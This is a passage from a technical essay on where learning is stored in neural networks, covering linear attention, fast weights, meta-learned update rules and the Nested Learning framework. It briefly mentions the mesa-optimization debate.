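| Trained TD transformer | Errors passed between layers | Every layer | Training |

Linear attention shows that location can depend on a programming choice, even though it seems the most concrete of these. One program can keep M and discard the keys and values, while another can keep the keys and values and compute Σ_j v_j (k_j · q) for each query without forming M. Apart from rounding, they give the same outputs. Whether this network has temporary weights is therefore a question about the program, not the function it computes.

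Practical questions about where the learning is stored still have clear answers. To undo what the network has learned since meta-training, an engineer must clear M in one program and the list in the other. Copying either one transfers that learning. Interventions are also still informative, provided the experimenter specifies exactly which numbers they fix. MetODS can still learn a new maze if the experimenter freezes everything the outer loop trained, but not if they freeze W.

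In animals, the location of the adaptive mechanism is a physical fact rather than a convention. Rapid changes in synapses inspired Chalvidal and colleagues, but the same equations could describe a pattern of sustained activity, so researchers would need an experiment to distinguish the two. The short-lived changes in neurotransmitter release that Hattori and colleagues could not rule out in their mice would literally be fast weights.

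### How often the numbers change

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose treating a network and its training procedure as a set of memories, each of which compresses its own stream of data, and ranking them by how many times they update per data point. Linear attention then has two levels. The slow level trains the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and the fast level changes M. They show that adding vkᵀ to M is a step of gradient descent on a loss that falls as Mk lines up with v. The feedforward weights of a deployed transformer have an update frequency of zero, whereas Behrouz and colleagues assign its attention a frequency of infinity because it computes a new solution from the whole context each time.

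This view includes stores that the usual two categories leave out. Many training algorithms keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, which is neither a weight nor an activation. Behrouz and colleagues treat it as another memory, which engineers usually discard when training ends. They also consider linear attention in which M starts from a trained matrix instead of zero. The starting matrix is an ordinary weight, but the context changes it from the first token onwards. Their own architecture, Hope, includes feedforward blocks that update at different intermediate rates.

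They also call pretraining a form of in-context learning, with the whole training set as the context. This is consistent with their definitions, but we would then need new words to distinguish clearing a conversation from retraining a model.

A classification by speed helps answer how soon an agent will adapt and which of its memories is likely to be out of date. Behaviour can help answer both questions, but it can't help locate the memory. How often a memory is updated doesn't determine how long it lasts. Without decay, the first token's contribution to M remains in the sum until a reset, whereas a weight that changes only once a day can lose what it stored one day in the next day's update.

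### Where the update rule came from

Another option is to reserve "training" for rules that engineers wrote, such as backpropagation, and to call a rule "inner" if training produced it. This separates the outer loop from the frozen bandit network very well, but it doesn't separate weights from state. System B learns in its state by a hand-designed rule, and MetODS changes its connections by a rule whose coefficients came from training. Most systems in the table are mixtures, in which engineers chose the form of the update and training set the details.

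The TD transformer raises a more basic difficulty, which is that full access to a network doesn't reveal whether its algorithm was designed or learned. Wang, Blaser and colleagues wrote one set of matrices by hand and obtained nearly the same set by training. If the two sets matched exactly, one network would have a designed rule and the other a learned one, even though every number in them was the same. Someone would need records of how each network was built to tell which was which.

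The origin of an update rule still matters when predicting what a network will do in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers can work out how a rule they wrote will handle unusual data, but if training produced the rule, they first have to discover what it is. The same concern lies behind the debate about mesa-optimization. An inner optimizer could keep its intermediate results in a matrix, a list of keys and values, or the errors passed between layers.
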